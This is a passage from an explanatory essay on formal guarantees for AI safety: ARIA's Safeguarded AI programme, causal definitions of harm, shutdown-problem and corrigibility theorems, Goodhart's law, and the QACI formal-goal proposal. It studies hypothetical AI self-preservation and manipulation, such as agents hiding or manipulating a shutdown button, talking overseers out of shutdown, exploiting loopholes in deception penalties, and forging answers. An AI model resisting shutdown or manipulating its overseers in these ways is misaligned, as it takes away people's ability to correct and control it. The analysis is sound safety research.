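The most disputed example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make dangerous sequences. If "dangerous" means "on this list", the requirement concerns only the machine's inputs and outputs. Hatfield-Dodds understands the proposal as requiring a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann thinks over-approximation makes the task much easier. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would check each of its proteins against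 each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could help it enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. It would cover only viral infection, whereas the 2024 paper's DNA-screening example also includes sequences that people could use to produce toxic chemicals.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

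The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification and a world model.

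In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled ARIA's £18 million plan to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He named a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he later told The Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing is to control and mitigate the harm.

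Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann its director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that an international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and has moved the £18 million to tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models.

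The thesis describes these tools mostly as goals. One is a common mathematical language for world models, which should cover continuous motion, chance, neural networks and both kinds of uncertainty. Others are a database that accepts a theorem only with its proof, and monitors that compare observations with the world model. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed some of the theoretical projects as closed and others as active, and funding for cybersecurity applications was still open.

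Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, the trusted base will increasingly consist of the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore also funds ways for people to inspect these, such as software that searches for hidden assumptions and for cases where a specification gives the wrong answer. Such software might reveal that the robot's proof assumes a top speed of 1.6 m/s.

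## Mathematical definitions of harm and corrigibility

The warehouse owner could write the robot requirement as a limit on distance. Many people want a more general guarantee from an AI system, such as that it never harms anyone or never resists being switched off. Researchers have defined both ideas exactly, and a verifier could in principle check a system against these definitions. But the definitions contain variables, and someone who knows about patients or off switches has to determine what the variables stand for and what values they take.

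### Causes, utilities and a default

Philosophers have struggled to define harm, and one, Ben Bradley, proposed giving up the concept. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern reply in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that regulators need it, since a draft of the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. They define harm using structural causal models.

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, and each of the others has an equation that gives its value. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

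Suppose a patient has an ear infection, the doctor withholds a drug, and the patient loses some hearing. Let T be 1 if the doctor gives the drug and 0 if not. For an infected patient, the equation for the outcome O gives recovery if T = 1 and hearing loss if T = 0. Here T = 0, but if we set T to 1 and recalculate O, the patient recovers.

The definition adds a utility function u, which gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1, and a default utility d. An action harms a person, who ends up with outcome o, if there is an alternative action for which both of these conditions hold:

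- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** The action, rather than the alternative, caused o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

Let hearing loss have a utility of 0.6 and recovery 0.9. H2 holds, because withholding the drug caused the worse of the two outcomes. Whether H1 holds depends on the default:

| Default utility d | A possible reason for choosing it | Is 0.6 < d? | Did the doctor harm the patient? |
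|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The drug is standard treatment, and patients can expect it | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | The drug is scarce and experimental, and nobody is entitled to it | no | no |

Both rows have the same equations, outcomes and utilities. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this point with a waiter who gets no tip. He has been harmed if the default includes a tip, as it plausibly does in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect one. They give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows what people disagree about. In another of their cases, an automated scanner that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes that were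 possible under its policy of using the scanner.

A badly chosen default can make the definition useless. If d = 0, H1 is never true, because no utility is below 0. A verifier could then prove that no AI system ever harms anyone.

### Which alternatives the model includes

The verdict also depends on which actions the model includes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Let this outcome have a utility of 0.5, a collision with the stationary car a utility of 0, and no injury a utility of 1, which is also the default utility.

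The steering harmed Bob, although a simple comparison suggests otherwise because he would have been worse off if the car had done nothing. The theory of causation behind H2 lets us keep some variables at their actual values while we change others. The car did not in fact hit the stationary car, and if we keep that fixed and remove the steering, Bob is uninjured. The steering did not "strictly" harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative, with nothing else held fixed, would not have led to something even worse. The manufacturer can use this to argue that the harm was justified.

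Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle. The manufacturer's standard allows drivers ten seconds to react, and the collision was eight seconds away. The car strictly harmed Bob if the modeller adds "alert the driver" to the possible actions and Bob is as good a driver as he claims, but the definition doesn't determine how well he drives.

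*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what an agent did with a default action, so it needs no default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a terrible and very rare allergic reaction. The doctor took the default action, so there is no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues consider the two accounts nearly equivalent for strict harm, apart from a cut-off at the default utility and a search over all possible default actions. Both accounts require someone to supply a standard of comparison.

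### Five conditions on an off switch

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted to give it a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down after a press of the button.
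2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds new agents and subsystems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, makes an observation and acts again. The shutdown button counts as pressed if the observation belongs to a set called Press. An obvious design rewards the agent for achieving its normal goal if the button is not pressed and for shutting down if it is, but then the size of the reward for shutting down matters.

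Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing its shift and c points for shutting down after a press, and the chance of a press is 50%. By hiding the button, it can lower that chance to 10%. By frightening people, it can raise it to 90%. Either trick costs it one of the 10 points if it finishes the shift. Its expected scores are:

| c | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Frighten people |
|---|---|---|---|
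| 2 | **6** | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot hides the button when c = 2 and frightens people into pressing it when c = 20. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards set too low or too high create such incentives. Only a value near 10 avoids both problems here, and the right value changes as the robot's prospects change.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a correction that adjusts the reward automatically, so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not a press occurs. The paper proves that such an agent never sacrifices any of its normal goal just to change the probability of a press. But before the observation, the agent chooses as if no press will occur. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm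 that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Since the agent assumes no press, it expects 10 and builds the arm, which violates condition 3.

Condition 4 also fails. If the agent writes software for construction machines, it won't give up even the slightest progress toward its normal goal to make them respond to the button. By the same theorem, it would not spend a second fixing a loose wire in the button if that delayed its work.

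### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley proved related results for a wider class of agents in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his main scenario, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate the button, as long as the results are the same. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running tries to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down tries to cause one.

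A second theorem suggests that useful agents usually have such a preference. Suppose a robot can make zero to five deliveries in either a short shift that ends in shutdown or a full shift. It prefers more deliveries to fewer, and for any two results, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. It can't be indifferent between one short-shift result and each of two different full-shift results, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between those two, and it prefers the one with more deliveries. So it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs of a short-shift and a full-shift result. A third theorem shows that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will sometimes give up something to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

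These proofs are about preferences, and whether a particular AI system meets their conditions is an empirical question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that formal versions of the problem need substantial further assumptions. For example, the conclusion that many agents would resist shutdown also depends on the plausible premise that they expect to achieve more by staying on.

One way to avoid the theorems' conclusions is to train an agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because no simple formula determines which actions count as manipulation. An agent could hide its behaviour, use misleading arguments or build a decoy button, and training it against all three could still leave out another form of manipulation.

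### When the signal and the decision differ

In the model of Soares and colleagues, "pressed" describes what the agent observes. If Ann decides to stop the robot and presses the button, but the radio link fails, the observation is outside Press. The robot keeps working, and every theorem about it still holds. If a child leans on the button, the robot shuts down although nobody decided to stop it. The arm that presses the button after tails also does so without a human decision. To connect the theorems to what people decide, the engineer needs a domain assumption that the signal arrives exactly when the people in charge decide to stop the robot.

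*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses two variables where the 2015 model has one. The human's message contains a shutdown instruction, a\*, and a separate variable, a, determines whether the robot shuts down. A robot that receives a\* = 1 and sets a = 0 has blocked its own shutdown, so a formal rule can forbid this. But a\* is still part of a message, which may not match the human's decision. Even a perfect record of Ann's decisions would not be enough if the robot had talked her out of pressing the button, because the record would match her decision and the robot would not have broken the rule.

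*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a design for corrigible agents, with proofs. An assistant can act at once (which disables the off switch), turn itself off, or wait for a human to reply ON or OFF. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward deferring to the human, preserving the switch, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The first utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or turning itself off.

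Suppose the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task utility lies between −1 and 1. Waiting never affects the switch, so even if the assistant lies, causes the largest side effect and fails at its task, it scores 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. Acting at once or turning itself off scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, so the best policy is to always wait. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is largely built into the first utility, which rewards waiting and outweighs the rest.

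The definition of a working switch also assumes part of the result. The switch is functional in a given state if waiting and then receiving OFF leads to an off state. But Nayebi's set of off states includes, by definition, every state reached this way, so the switch counts as functional in every state, even if someone has cut its cable and the assistant keeps running. To fix this, someone would have to specify the off states independently. This is hard, as Soares and colleagues point out, because an agent operating heavy machinery may endanger people nearby if it stops at once.

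Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can do harm. If acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human always replies ON, the assistant waits, tells the truth and then acts, which is the more harmful option. To prove that the assistant benefits people, Nayebi assumes "vigilance", meaning that the human replies OFF whenever the available information implies that acting is worse than shutting down. This is a claim about how people behave, like the assumption that nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 1.6 m/s.

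### Goodhart's law and the worst error

In practice, developers would have to train an AI system to estimate these utilities. For current language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model assigns to a symbol that stops its output. This is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people care about, so Goodhart's law is a concern here too. Even a proxy that is rarely wrong can lead an agent to choose very bad actions if the agent searches hard for high scores.

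Suppose the true values of plans lie between 0 and 10, and a proxy gets them all right except that it gives 1 plan in 10,000 an extra 20 points. Its mean-squared error, the average of the squared mistakes, is only 20² / 10,000 = 0.04. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick an overrated one whenever it has found one:

| Randomly drawn plans the agent compares | Chance that it picks an overrated plan |
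|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

The proxy is the same in every row, and only the amount of search changes.

Goodhart's law does not hold for every proxy. If a proxy's score is within ε of the true value for every plan, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, however many plans the agent compares. This is because the proxy can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. The guarantee therefore depends on the largest error, not the average. The abstract of Nayebi's paper describes a guarantee for utilities learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorems assume a limit on the error for every possible history. Nayebi calls the remaining problem an ordinary one of machine learning. That seems too optimistic, since tests on sample cases mostly measure average error and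 may miss rare cases with large errors.

Soares and colleagues describe a real case in which two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting designs unexpectedly used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers. Soares and colleagues expect similar trouble from penalties for deception, because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the formal definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such loopholes.

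An agent designed to be uncertain about what people want still needs an accurate reward function. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which such agents fail the conditions for corrigibility because their programmers made errors in the reward function. Earlier proofs that such agents would defer to humans assumed there were no such errors.

The causal definition of harm has a similar weakness if the default depends on what patients usually receive. A hospital system that withheld a drug for long enough would lower the default and might then count as harmless, even though its patients were no better off.

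### An argument that nobody can specify harm completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, that a complete specification of harm is impossible whenever the facts about harm lie outside the system. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of a situation as harmful or harmless, and R the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is. If half of all situations are harmful, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(O; R) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know R:

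I(O; R) = H(O) − H(O | R)

H(O | R) is the uncertainty about O that remains once R is known. By Young's theorem, I(O; R) is always less than H(O), so H(O | R) is always greater than zero.

The proof sketch is circular. It starts from the premise that O, being external, contains information that R lacks. This means that H(O | R) is greater than 0, which by the equation above is the theorem itself.

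The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose an outside committee classifies ten of twenty chemicals as harmful, and an engineer copies the list into a specification. The committee's decision is external to the specification, but anyone who knows the list knows the classification of every chemical. If each chemical is equally likely to come up, H(O) and I(O; R) are both 1 bit.

Young proposes the ratio I(O; R) / H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. The copied list has the highest possible ratio, 1. If the engineer swaps the labels "harmful" and "harmless" while copying the list, the ratio is still 1, because one can infer the right label from each wrong one. But the specification now permits every harmful chemical and forbids every harmless one. Mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it can't detect this error.

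Young also gives a version that he presents as testable, that I(O; R) is never greater than H(O). This is true of any two variables, so no experiment could refute it. In Young's example, people classify 1,000 medical cases, H(O) is 0.8 bits, and the system's predictions capture 0.4 bits. That shows a gap in this system, but not that every system must have one.

Young also offers three conjectures about concepts that people interpret in different ways, which he describes as having positive "semantic entropy". The first is that no formal system can guarantee alignment with such a concept. To support it, Young infers from H(O) > 0 that I(O; R) < H(O), but the list of chemicals is a counterexample to this step too. The other two are that an agent can't fully trust its own criteria for such a concept, and that no finite learning process can completely capture the concept's meaning. Young acknowledges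 that the proof depends on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge.

Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent in every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, we can describe an agent that does something forbidden if and only if P eventually stops. A general checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result doesn't prevent anyone from defining corrigibility or proving that a particular agent is corrigible.

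Young's best evidence is a triage example. A hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and "minimise harm" could mean reducing the total harm or protecting the person who would suffer most. If people disagree about which it means, there is no single true classification O for a specification to match. The hospital can write either rule exactly, and a verifier can check a triage system against it, but the staff have to choose the rule first.

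## Goals written entirely as mathematics

A triage rule still contains the concepts of a patient and an injury. Some researchers think such concepts are too fragile for an AI system far more capable than today's, because the system may replace them as it learns. They want to give it a formal goal, an objective defined wholly by a mathematical expression, with no undefined human concepts. The main advocate of this approach is Tamsin Leake, who founded the research organisation Orthogonal and writes online as carado. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) divides the work into building a formal goal that would lead to good worlds when pursued, and designing an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it.

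Orthogonal's best candidate for a purely mathematical goal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Its formula has no symbol for people, harm or safety, but an AI that pursues it is supposed to do what a particular person would want after long reflection.

### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states that its model of the world contains. Programmers usually define the agent's goal in terms of these, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent adopts a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all.

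The diamond maximiser is a thought experiment about the same difficulty. Programmers with unlimited computing power want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, an aim that involves no moral disagreements. They define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. This works while the AI's model treats atoms as basic objects. Once the AI learns that atoms consist of nuclei and electrons, it needs a translation of "carbon atom", such as "a nucleus with six protons". It then has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen, and atoms at the surface, which have fewer than four carbon neighbours. Several translations may classify every known diamond the same way but differ on materials that only the AI could make.

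Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the environment, and an agent whose goal depends only on a signal may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. A function U assigns a value to each state of the old model, and a map φ assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is the expected value of U under that distribution. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other as accurately as possible.

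He tests this on an agent in a corridor that it believes to have four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map that de Blanc's program found gives the values in the third column below. The last column uses the same map for a different goal, standing in old cell 3:

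| New cell | Old cell under φ | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The result for the right end is what most people would expect. The agent's signals differ at the two ends of the corridor, so φ can't swap the ends the way Putnam's permutation argument swaps a person and a mannequin. The result for the other goal, old cell 3, is less clear. If the programmers chose that cell because a charger stood there, the charger could be in new cell 3 or new cell 4. The map favors new cell 4, but neither model contains information about chargers. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it can't handle large models.

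Stuart Armstrong has worked on extending human concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as "mass" to special relativity or "hot dog" to a new combination of sausage and bread (AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). Advocates of formal goals want to leave out concepts that would need extending. The definition of "the largest prime number below 10¹⁰⁰" stays the same even if an AI completely revises its physics. The AI's beliefs about which number that is can still change, and mathematicians disagree about the foundations of their subject, though far less about what a given program will print.

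### Utility as the result of deliberation

Nobody can write human values down as a formula. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a process that would arrive at the right values, without specifying the values themselves. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility of a world w is how good the writer would judge w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This definition is still in English and depends on the words "I", "judge" and "idealized".

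Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace such words with mathematics. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the two main parts of the construction are a mathematical model of a single human brain and a specification of an environment for it. The modelled person deliberates in that environment, and the outcome defines the utility that the AI should maximise. No existing computer could run the model for long enough, so the AI would have to reason about what the person would conclude.

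This formula's real-world content is its description of a person's brain. No axiom determines what that brain is like, so somebody has to measure it and include the measurements in the definition. The measurements will fit more than one model, so the definition also needs a rule for choosing between models. The chosen model might predict the person's behaviour well in a laboratory but badly in an idealised environment unlike anything the person has experienced.

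*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that the proposal starts by assuming consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, because that is the easiest ethical theory to teach a computer. Christiano didn't consider the construction an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

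### A file of random bits

QACI identifies a person through a computer file, so it needs no brain measurements. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* develops the idea step by step through a conversation between fictional characters. Suppose Ann has agreed to be the person. Engineers generate several gigabytes of random bits, called q, and Ann looks at the file straight away. It contains noise, so she does nothing. If it had contained a readable question, she would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer in another file.

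The goal is to choose the action that scores highest according to the answer Ann would have given. To define this without words such as "Ann" or "file", the formula has to locate q among all possible universes, replace it with a question, and find the answer in what happens next. A string of bits is much easier to locate than diamond, because it has an exact definition that doesn't depend on physics. Leake calls such strings "blobs".

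*formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, begins with a set of possible world-states and a distribution over initial states. A universal quantum Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any quantum algorithm, computes what follows from each initial state. If some quantum algorithm describes our physics, at least one initial state leads to our world. One objection is that physics uses real numbers with infinitely many digits. Leake replies that a program can compute the universe repeatedly, with more digits each time, and that nobody inside it could tell the difference.

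The formula also needs a way to prefer simple descriptions. Leake and Persson suggest a "simplicity prior" that gives an object x a weight proportional to:

Σ 1 / (2^|i| · (n + 1))²

The sum is over all programs i and numbers of steps n such that program i has printed x after n steps, and |i| is the length of i in bits. Short, fast programs therefore contribute most. The square keeps the total finite. Without it, the 2^L programs of length L would together contribute the same amount for every L, and the sum would be infinite.

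### Two ways to find three bits

To locate a blob b in a world-state, the formula uses pairs of programs, f and g. Program f takes a world-state apart into a blob and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. Program g puts a world-state together from a blob and τ. A pair counts only if f finds b in the original world-state, and if for every blob b″ of the same length:

f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ)

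So whatever blob g inserts, f must find it again and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose that the whole world consists of the eight bits 01011101, and that b is 101. This string occurs twice, as bits 2–4 and as bits 6–8. Let bits 2–4 be the file on Ann's computer and bits 6–8 the flicker of a faulty lamp. Two pairs of programs find b, and we can use either to insert 010 instead:

| Pair | Where f finds 101 | τ | World-state after inserting 010 | Length of the program that prints the pair |
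|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | bits 2–4 | 01101 | 00101101 | 20 bits |
| Lamp | bits 6–8 | 01011 | 01011010 | 24 bits |

Both pairs satisfy the condition, but only the first changes what Ann reads. If each pair has only one program that prints it, and both programs take the same number of steps, the prior gives the file a weight proportional to 1/2⁴⁰ and the lamp a weight proportional to 1/2⁴⁸. The lamp's four extra bits make its weight 2⁸ = 256 times smaller than the file's, so the file gets 256/257, or about 99.6%, of the total.

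The formula also divides each pair's weight by the time f and g take to run, so the two locations would have equal weight if the file's pair took 256 times as long to run as the lamp's. Finally, it gives more weight to pairs whose altered world-states share much of their past with the original, so a pair that changed Ann's childhood along with the file would lose weight.

Three bits are far too few, because they turn up by chance in about one place in eight. A pair can also satisfy the condition by containing part of the answer. For example, f could read bits 3–5, which are 011, and flip the first two to get 101, and g could flip them back. To do this with a random blob of n bits, the programs have to contain about n bits of instructions on which bits to flip, and by the formula this reduces the weight by a factor of about 2²ⁿ. For a file of several gigabytes, the reduction is so large that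 a pair that reads the bits from the real file should have far more weight.

### From a counterfactual question to a score

Besides q, the formula contains two very large strings, μ₁ and μ₂, which Leake and Persson call observations. They might include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code, a language model and an explanation of QACI itself. The engineers record μ₁ before they generate q, and μ₂ afterwards but before they start the AI. The calculation then has seven steps:

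1. Choose an initial state of the universe, and a piece of information that all the searches may share, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory.
2. Locate μ₁ in the future of that initial state.
3. Locate μ₂ in the future of the world-state that contains μ₁.
4. Locate q in the future of the world-state that contains μ₁, and keep the result only if μ₂ comes after q.
5. Replace q with a fixed question, such as "return a good scoring of actions", followed by zeros to fill the file.
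6. Locate an answer in the futures of the altered world-state.
7. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each possible action a score from 0 to 1.

The formula takes a weighted sum of the results of every way of carrying out these steps. For each location of the question, it rescales the weights of the answers to add up to 1, so that a universe doesn't count for less just because Ann's answer is harder to find there.

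Ann's answer can contain a further QACI question instead of a finished scoring function, so that another counterfactual Ann gets another week to work on her notes. Many such weeks can form a network. If one Ann dies before she answers, later Anns can notice and carry on with the other answers.

To see how the location affects the final score, suppose that Ann's answer favours action X and that a search starting from the lamp finds some other answer that favours action Y. With simple averaging, the scores are:

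| Action | Ann's score | Score in the other answer | Average if the file is 4 bits simpler | Average if the lamp is 4 bits simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The AI looks for the action with the highest average, returns it and stops. Leake suggests the action could be a Linux command, which the engineers then run. She expects a sufficiently capable AI would use its one command to build and launch a better AI.

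### Whether the formula is about our world

Once the engineers have filled in every constant, an action's score is a mathematical quantity, like the largest prime below 10¹⁰⁰. It would be the same even if Ann had never lived. Leake accepts this, writing that the AI "doesn't need to know that its math points to the world it's in".

The strings q, μ₁ and μ₂ do come from our world, since the engineers recorded them here. In the formula, though, they are only strings. If somebody in another galaxy tossed coins and happened to get the same bits, they could write the same formula, and every action would have the same score. The strings' origin matters because it gives the engineers a reason to expect that the simplest way to find them leads to Earth. Three assumptions support that expectation:

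- Our universe is among those that the formula covers, and it has a reasonably large weight there.
- The short, fast programs that find the strings find the engineers' own files.
- Ann would give a good answer.

These assumptions play the same role for QACI as Jackson's domain assumptions do for a lift. The evidence for the first comes from our physics, and the evidence for the third comes from knowledge of Ann. The second is a mathematical question for any given universe, but nobody can work out the answer. The answer also depends on which machine runs the programs in the simplicity prior, which Leake and Persson leave open. In the toy example, a machine with a short built-in instruction for reading bits 6–8 would favour the lamp.

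One comment on *The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 defence of QACI, discusses the theory that people refer to things by describing them. We can refer to "the contents of the box I see in front of me" without knowing what is in the box. QACI works similarly, but its formula has no words like "box" and "me" that already refer to something. It can pick Ann out only by structure, so an exact copy of Ann's world in a simulation fits the description as well as the original does.

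The formula is therefore best understood as having mathematical content but no physical content of its own. Engineers choose the data so that the formula will pick out something real, but whether it does depends on facts about the universe that the formula can't guarantee. Failure would not show up as an error, because every action would still have a score. *The formal goal is a pointer* acknowledges that an AI with a failed pointer would maximise something else.

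### Wrong locations and forged answers

Leake distinguishes naive errors of location from adversarial ones. In a naive error, the formula picks out the right bits in an irrelevant place, like the lamp. Leake hopes such errors point in random directions and the correct locations outweigh them. This is plausible if the correct location has most of the weight, as in the toy example, but it depends on the same unproved assumption about the prior.

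Adversarial errors are harder to handle, because a powerful AI that appeared after Ann's week could fill its surroundings with files that look like her answers but serve its own aims. Leake and Persson include two defences. First, for each pair of programs, the formula uses only the world-states with the highest weight, which should be those soonest after the question. Second, each answer must carry a signature, a long string computed from the answer and the question by a function they call ExpensiveHash. This function must require too much computation for the AI to evaluate it in any way, but little enough for people to evaluate it outside the AI.

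They don't define such a function, but they suggest that it might require a quantum computer while the AI has only an ordinary one. Until somebody defines it, QACI is not a goal written entirely as mathematics. Leake also asks whether an alien superintelligence could forge any file by trying every possible string in different branches of a quantum universe, and would like someone who knows more physics to find out. The formula could also combine scoring functions by a bargaining rule called Rose instead of averaging them, which is meant to make it harder for hostile scoring functions to gain influence through threats.

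### Hypothetical people under influence

In the counterfactual, Ann opens a file that should contain noise and finds a question. The example question has 32 characters, or 256 bits in a common encoding, so a random generator would produce it at the start of a file about once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Ann can conclude that she is almost certainly hypothetical, and she might panic or stop caring about the task. In Leake's dialogue, one character replies that some people understand this situation well enough to act correctly in it, and claims to be one of them. This reply is a prediction about human psychology in conditions nobody has experienced.

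If the AI wrote the questions, it could word them to manipulate Ann into giving whatever answer was easiest to satisfy. QACI prevents this by fixing the first question in advance, having Ann write any later ones, and placing her week before the AI's launch. The AI therefore has no direct way to influence her. However, somebody else could launch a dangerous AI during the hypothetical week, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem.

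Ann's own judgement is a further risk. A critic of *The formal goal is a pointer* asks how QACI would have dealt with Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed. Either might have had bad values, or good values and bad reasoning. The post's defender is 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on almost the same values if they were rational enough. The critic doubts this and thinks that enormous power may change a person's values. He would rather have the AI follow a social process that most people could trust. His worry seems justified, since 60% is low confidence for a goal that an AI might pursue without further correction.

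### A score that nobody can compute

Calculating a score exactly would mean simulating entire universes. Even unlimited time would not be enough, because the formula uses only programs that stop on every input, and no program can identify all of those.

*The formal goal is a pointer* replies that the AI doesn't need to do the calculation, because a highly capable AI will learn what people value anyway and the goal only has to point to that knowledge. Leake similarly argues that nobody can compute the history of the universe up to the present, but people can still guess that a boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle.

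This answers the objection that an intractable goal must be useless. But it doesn't show that the AI's guesses will be good, and the engineers can't compare a guess with the correct score. A commenter on the dialogue adds that the scheme probably wouldn't work at all until the AI was far more intelligent than people, whereas a safer plan would start with modest abilities and increase them gradually.

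Even a perfect formula would work only if the AI pursued it and nothing else. Leake says that an AI that cared about the physical world could kill everyone to get more computing power for the problem, so the plan requires engineers to confine the AI so that its one output is its only influence on the world. She considers this difficult, though easier than aligning an AI in the usual sense.

Leake's list of open problems also includes finding errors in the current mathematics and adapting the scheme to an AI that acts more than once. QACI is still a proposal. Its signature function is undefined, and no AI exists that can use it.

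## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

QACI's formula is hard to check partly because it is so long, but a specification of one line can also fail to express what its writer meant. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. She specifies that each number in the output list y must be no larger than the next one:

∀i (1 ≤ i < length(y) → yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁)

A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. She might add that every number in the input must occur in the output, and vice versa. That is still too weak, because for the input (2, 1, 2) it allows the output (1, 2), which has lost one of the 2s. The specification has to require that each number occur equally often in both lists. For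 the input (2, 1, 2), the three versions give these results:

| Output | In order | In order, same numbers | In order, same numbers equally often | What the engineer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| | accept | reject | reject | reject |
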